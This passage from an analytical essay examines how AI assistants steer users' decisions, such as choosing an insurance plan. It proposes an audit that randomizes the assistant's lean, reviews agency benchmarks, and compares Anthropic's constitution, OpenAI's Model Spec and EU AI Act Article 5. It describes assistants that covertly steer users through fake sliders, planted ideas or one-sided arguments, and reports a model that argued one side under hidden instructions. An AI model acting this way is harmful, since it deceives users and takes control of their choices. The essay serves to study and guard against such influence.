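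Commissions may pay for a service that users get free. Suppose insurers pay $200 when someone enrols in plan A and $100 when someone enrols in plan B, and half of users choose each. A flat $150 for either plan would bring the company the same income without rewarding it for steering people to plan A. Disclosing the commission is easier but, as with the bank's chatbot, may not reduce the assistant's influence.

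Training can also give an assistant a stake in the choice, if it rewards the assistant more when users choose A. Proposals to make assistants indifferent to what users end up wanting address part of this problem.

The sixth criterion excludes the fake sliders and the substituted letter. It is easy to test whether controls work. If each of Ruth's three sliders has five positions, a program can try all 125 combinations and record which plan each produces. A control that matters only in some cases should have a label explaining when. Some users may lose the pleasure of adjusting settings that do nothing, but the larger experiment on social media feeds found little such pleasure.

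### Auditing reported influence

An audit for the seventh criterion would begin like the Greenfields trial, by assigning the assistant's lean at random. Herdagdelen and colleagues asked how far the recommendation was the analysts' own. A rating of ownership can't be subtracted from a measured influence, so an audit needs a question whose answer is on the same scale as the influence.

Suppose 2,000 volunteers choose between plans A and B, and the assistant favours A for 1,000 of them and B for the rest. After choosing, each volunteer answers the question, "Would you have chosen the other plan if the assistant's preference had been reversed?"

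| Would a reversed lean have changed your choice? | Chose A when the assistant favoured A | Chose A when the assistant favoured B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (90 people in each group) | 85 (94%) | 5 (6%) | 89 points |
| No (910 people in each group) | 595 (65%) | 375 (41%) | 24 points |
| Everyone (1,000 people in each group) | 680 (68%) | 380 (38%) | 30 points |

Measured influence = 0.68 − 0.38 = 0.30

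Reported influence = 180 ÷ 2,000 = 0.09

Gap = 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21

With this many people, chance could move the gap by about 0.04 in either direction. If nobody chooses a plan just to defy the assistant, 0.30 is the share of people whose choice depended on its lean. If some do, the true share is higher, because each of them cancels out someone who followed the assistant. The gap is therefore a minimum estimate of how far users as a group underestimate the influence.

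People who answered "no" still chose A 24 points more often when the assistant favoured it. The company should treat this row with some caution, since the assistant's lean might also affect who answers "no". But the breakdown is useful because an overall gap of zero could hide mistakes, for instance if 30% of people reported being influenced but the assistant had mostly influenced others.

A company should publish an assistant's measured influence as well as the gap between that influence and users' estimates of it. An assistant with an influence of 0.9 would meet a criterion based only on the gap if its users knew how strong the influence was, as they might after openly delegating the decision. A company could also close the gap dishonestly by ending each conversation with a message saying that the assistant had strongly influenced the user. Outside researchers should therefore write the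 question used to collect these estimates and put it to users.

People's reports of what influenced them probably differ from what actually did. In the study described by The Transmitter, experienced estate agents mostly denied that altered prices had influenced them. An audit can use random assignment to detect such influence even when people don't notice it in their own decisions.

The audit itself steers people on purpose. With an influence of 0.30, the coin would determine which plan at least 600 of the 2,000 volunteers chose. If they didn't know about the experiment, the company would be doing the covert steering that the audit is meant to measure.

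It would be hard to justify this without consent, even though the ordinary assistant may already favour one plan for everybody.

The company should tell volunteers that the assistant may favour a randomly chosen plan in some conversations, without saying which conversations. It should include only people for whom both plans are defensible, and an independent ethics board should review the design. Afterwards, while volunteers can still change plans, the company should tell them which plan, if any, the assistant favoured. The initial warning may make volunteers more careful than ordinary users, so the audit could understate the assistant's usual influence.

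These safeguards seem adequate for an insurance plan that a person can still change, but they aren't adequate for a decision about surgery or leaving a spouse, where a few days of misplaced confidence could do lasting harm. For such decisions, volunteers could advise an invented person instead. That would be less realistic, but the coin toss wouldn't affect anyone's real decision.

### Scores from simulated users and felt agency

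Audits with real people are slow, so researchers also test assistants on simulated users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. One model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies.

Three of the behaviours bear directly on the criteria. Models scored 24% on average for asking clarifying questions when a request lacked crucial information, though several of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. They averaged 39% for leaving important life decisions to the user, and typically expressed hesitation but then recommended something anyway. When users cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, models averaged 42% for respecting that value instead of steering the user back towards conventional benefits. Anthropic's models supported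 agency most overall but scored lowest on this last test.

These models are more than a year old, and each test covered a single reply. The benchmark also depends on disputed judgements about what supports agency. An adviser that presented two plans fairly and then recommended one would probably score lower, although the criteria here allow this. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

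A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), ran 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten leading models, covering many aspects of wellbeing. Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Longer conversations can expose an assistant that keeps pressing its case. But tests with simulated users can't measure how much an assistant would change real people's choices, so neither benchmark can replace the audit.

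Other researchers ask people how much agency they feel. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) studies a creative tool that shows its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. If someone asks for a cat's party, the tool might ask about the theme and offer several answers, including "You Decide". It also draws an editable diagram that distinguishes what the user requested from what the AI inferred.

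Eight people from the researchers' institution tried the tool for 30 minutes. On average, they rated their overall sense of agency at 4.38 out of 5, where 3 meant no change, and all eight said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools. The study had no control group, and Wang and Pushkarna treat the results as exploratory.

They measured only felt agency, arguing that it doesn't reliably track what each party contributed and can't be calculated from the division of labour. That is a good reason not to infer people's feelings from the division of labour, but it is also a reason to measure actual control separately, since it can't be reliably inferred from the feeling.

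The tool's questions could resemble those of the idea-planting assistant. If every suggested party theme leads to a similar picture, a user may feel she has made many choices even though the AI determined most of the result. One participant who chose among options at every step felt no ownership of the final work and was no longer sure it was what they had wanted. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people different sets of suggestions and comparing the results with goals they had written down beforehand.

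### What current rules cover

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and encourage independent thinking. The constitution says that misleading framing and selective emphasis can be deceptive, and that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

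OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Examples in the 2025 versions include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively leaving out viewpoints. An insurer's instruction to favour plan A is harder to classify because the agenda would be the insurer's. An accidental lean is also harder to classify because it may involve no agenda.

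Both documents are about the model's conduct, so they may not apply to a box that the insurer's own web page ticks. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to KIberblick, the Greenfields trial used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which argued for one side when given hidden instructions to do so.

The EU's AI Act has legal force but sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

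The article separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The same thresholds of material distortion and significant harm apply. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 count financial and psychological harm as well as physical harm, and leave lawful persuasion outside the prohibition. They also note that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

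The table applies these texts to the five assistants, assuming a European company offers them. As before, the company earns more from plan A and hides this in every case except the open adviser's. The other four therefore fail the fifth criterion, and only an audit could show which of them fail the seventh.

| Assistant | Other criteria it fails | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Article 5 of the AI Act |
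|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open adviser | 3 | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Ticked box | 3, and arguably 1 and 2 | Unclear if the web page ticks the box | Unclear for the same reason | Probably allows it |
| One-sided arguments | 1, 2 and 3 | Rules it out if the emphasis misleads | Rules it out if the agenda counts as the assistant's | Probably allows it |
| Planted idea | 1, 2 and 3 | Rules it out | Rules it out on the same condition | Possibly a banned technique, but the harm is doubtful |
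| Fake sliders | 1, 2 and 6 | Rules it out as deception | Rules it out as deception | A deceptive technique, but the harm is doubtful |

The sliders come closest to breaching Article 5. They give Ruth a false idea of how she is choosing, and may well lead her to a plan she wouldn't otherwise have picked. But plan A is defensible, and it can cost her at most $2,980 more than B in a year. A regulator might still find the significant harm that Article 5 requires if that sum would ruin her, or if the high deductible made people put off operations. Without such facts, Article 5 probably prohibits none of the five. A case against the sliders would be more promising under EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

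The high threshold is understandable, since violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But it allows a company to comply with Article 5 and still take most of the control over a decision away from its users.

### The cost of friction

The main objection to the criteria is that they would make assistants slower and more tiresome. People often use an assistant because they don't want to think about something, and someone who asks for a dinner recipe doesn't want to hear the best case for a different dinner. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate best guess.

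Low ratings don't prove that friction is useless. Users tend to approve of potentially disempowering conversations at the time, so a more careful assistant could get lower ratings while giving people more control. But a company can't dismiss every complaint on these grounds, because some of the assistant's questions do waste users' time.

The objection applies mainly to the first three criteria, which give users more to read or answer. Honest controls, fair commissions and easy reversal take little of the user's time, and an audit needs only a sample of volunteers. A company could therefore apply the last four criteria to every kind of decision and adjust the first three to the stakes.

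The figures support adjusting them. Anthropic found the potential for severe disempowerment in at most about 1 in 1,000 conversations. If a company added a step to a million conversations and it took 138 seconds each time, as the display of alternative analyses did, users would spend about 38,000 hours on it. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and even if the step prevented every severe case, that would be about 38 hours per case.

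When a user wants a recipe, the assistant can simply choose one. When a user is choosing an insurance plan, it could ask whether they could cover a large bill, say which plan it favours and give a short case for the other. A decision about surgery deserves more time, especially because the user can't reverse it. The assistant may misjudge the stakes, so users should be able to ask for more or less help thinking a decision through.

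Users can also waive the first three criteria by openly delegating a decision. If Ruth tells the assistant to pick a plan, it needn't argue for the one it rejects, but the criteria on reversal and commissions still apply.

Scaling by stakes works less well when small choices add up. None of the four analytical decisions in the Greenfields trial looked as important as the final recommendation, yet together their randomly assigned leans predicted most of the recommendations. An agent could work without interruption and then show the few choices that would have changed the result, as the display of alternative analyses did. KIberblick reports a related suggestion that organisations decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them.
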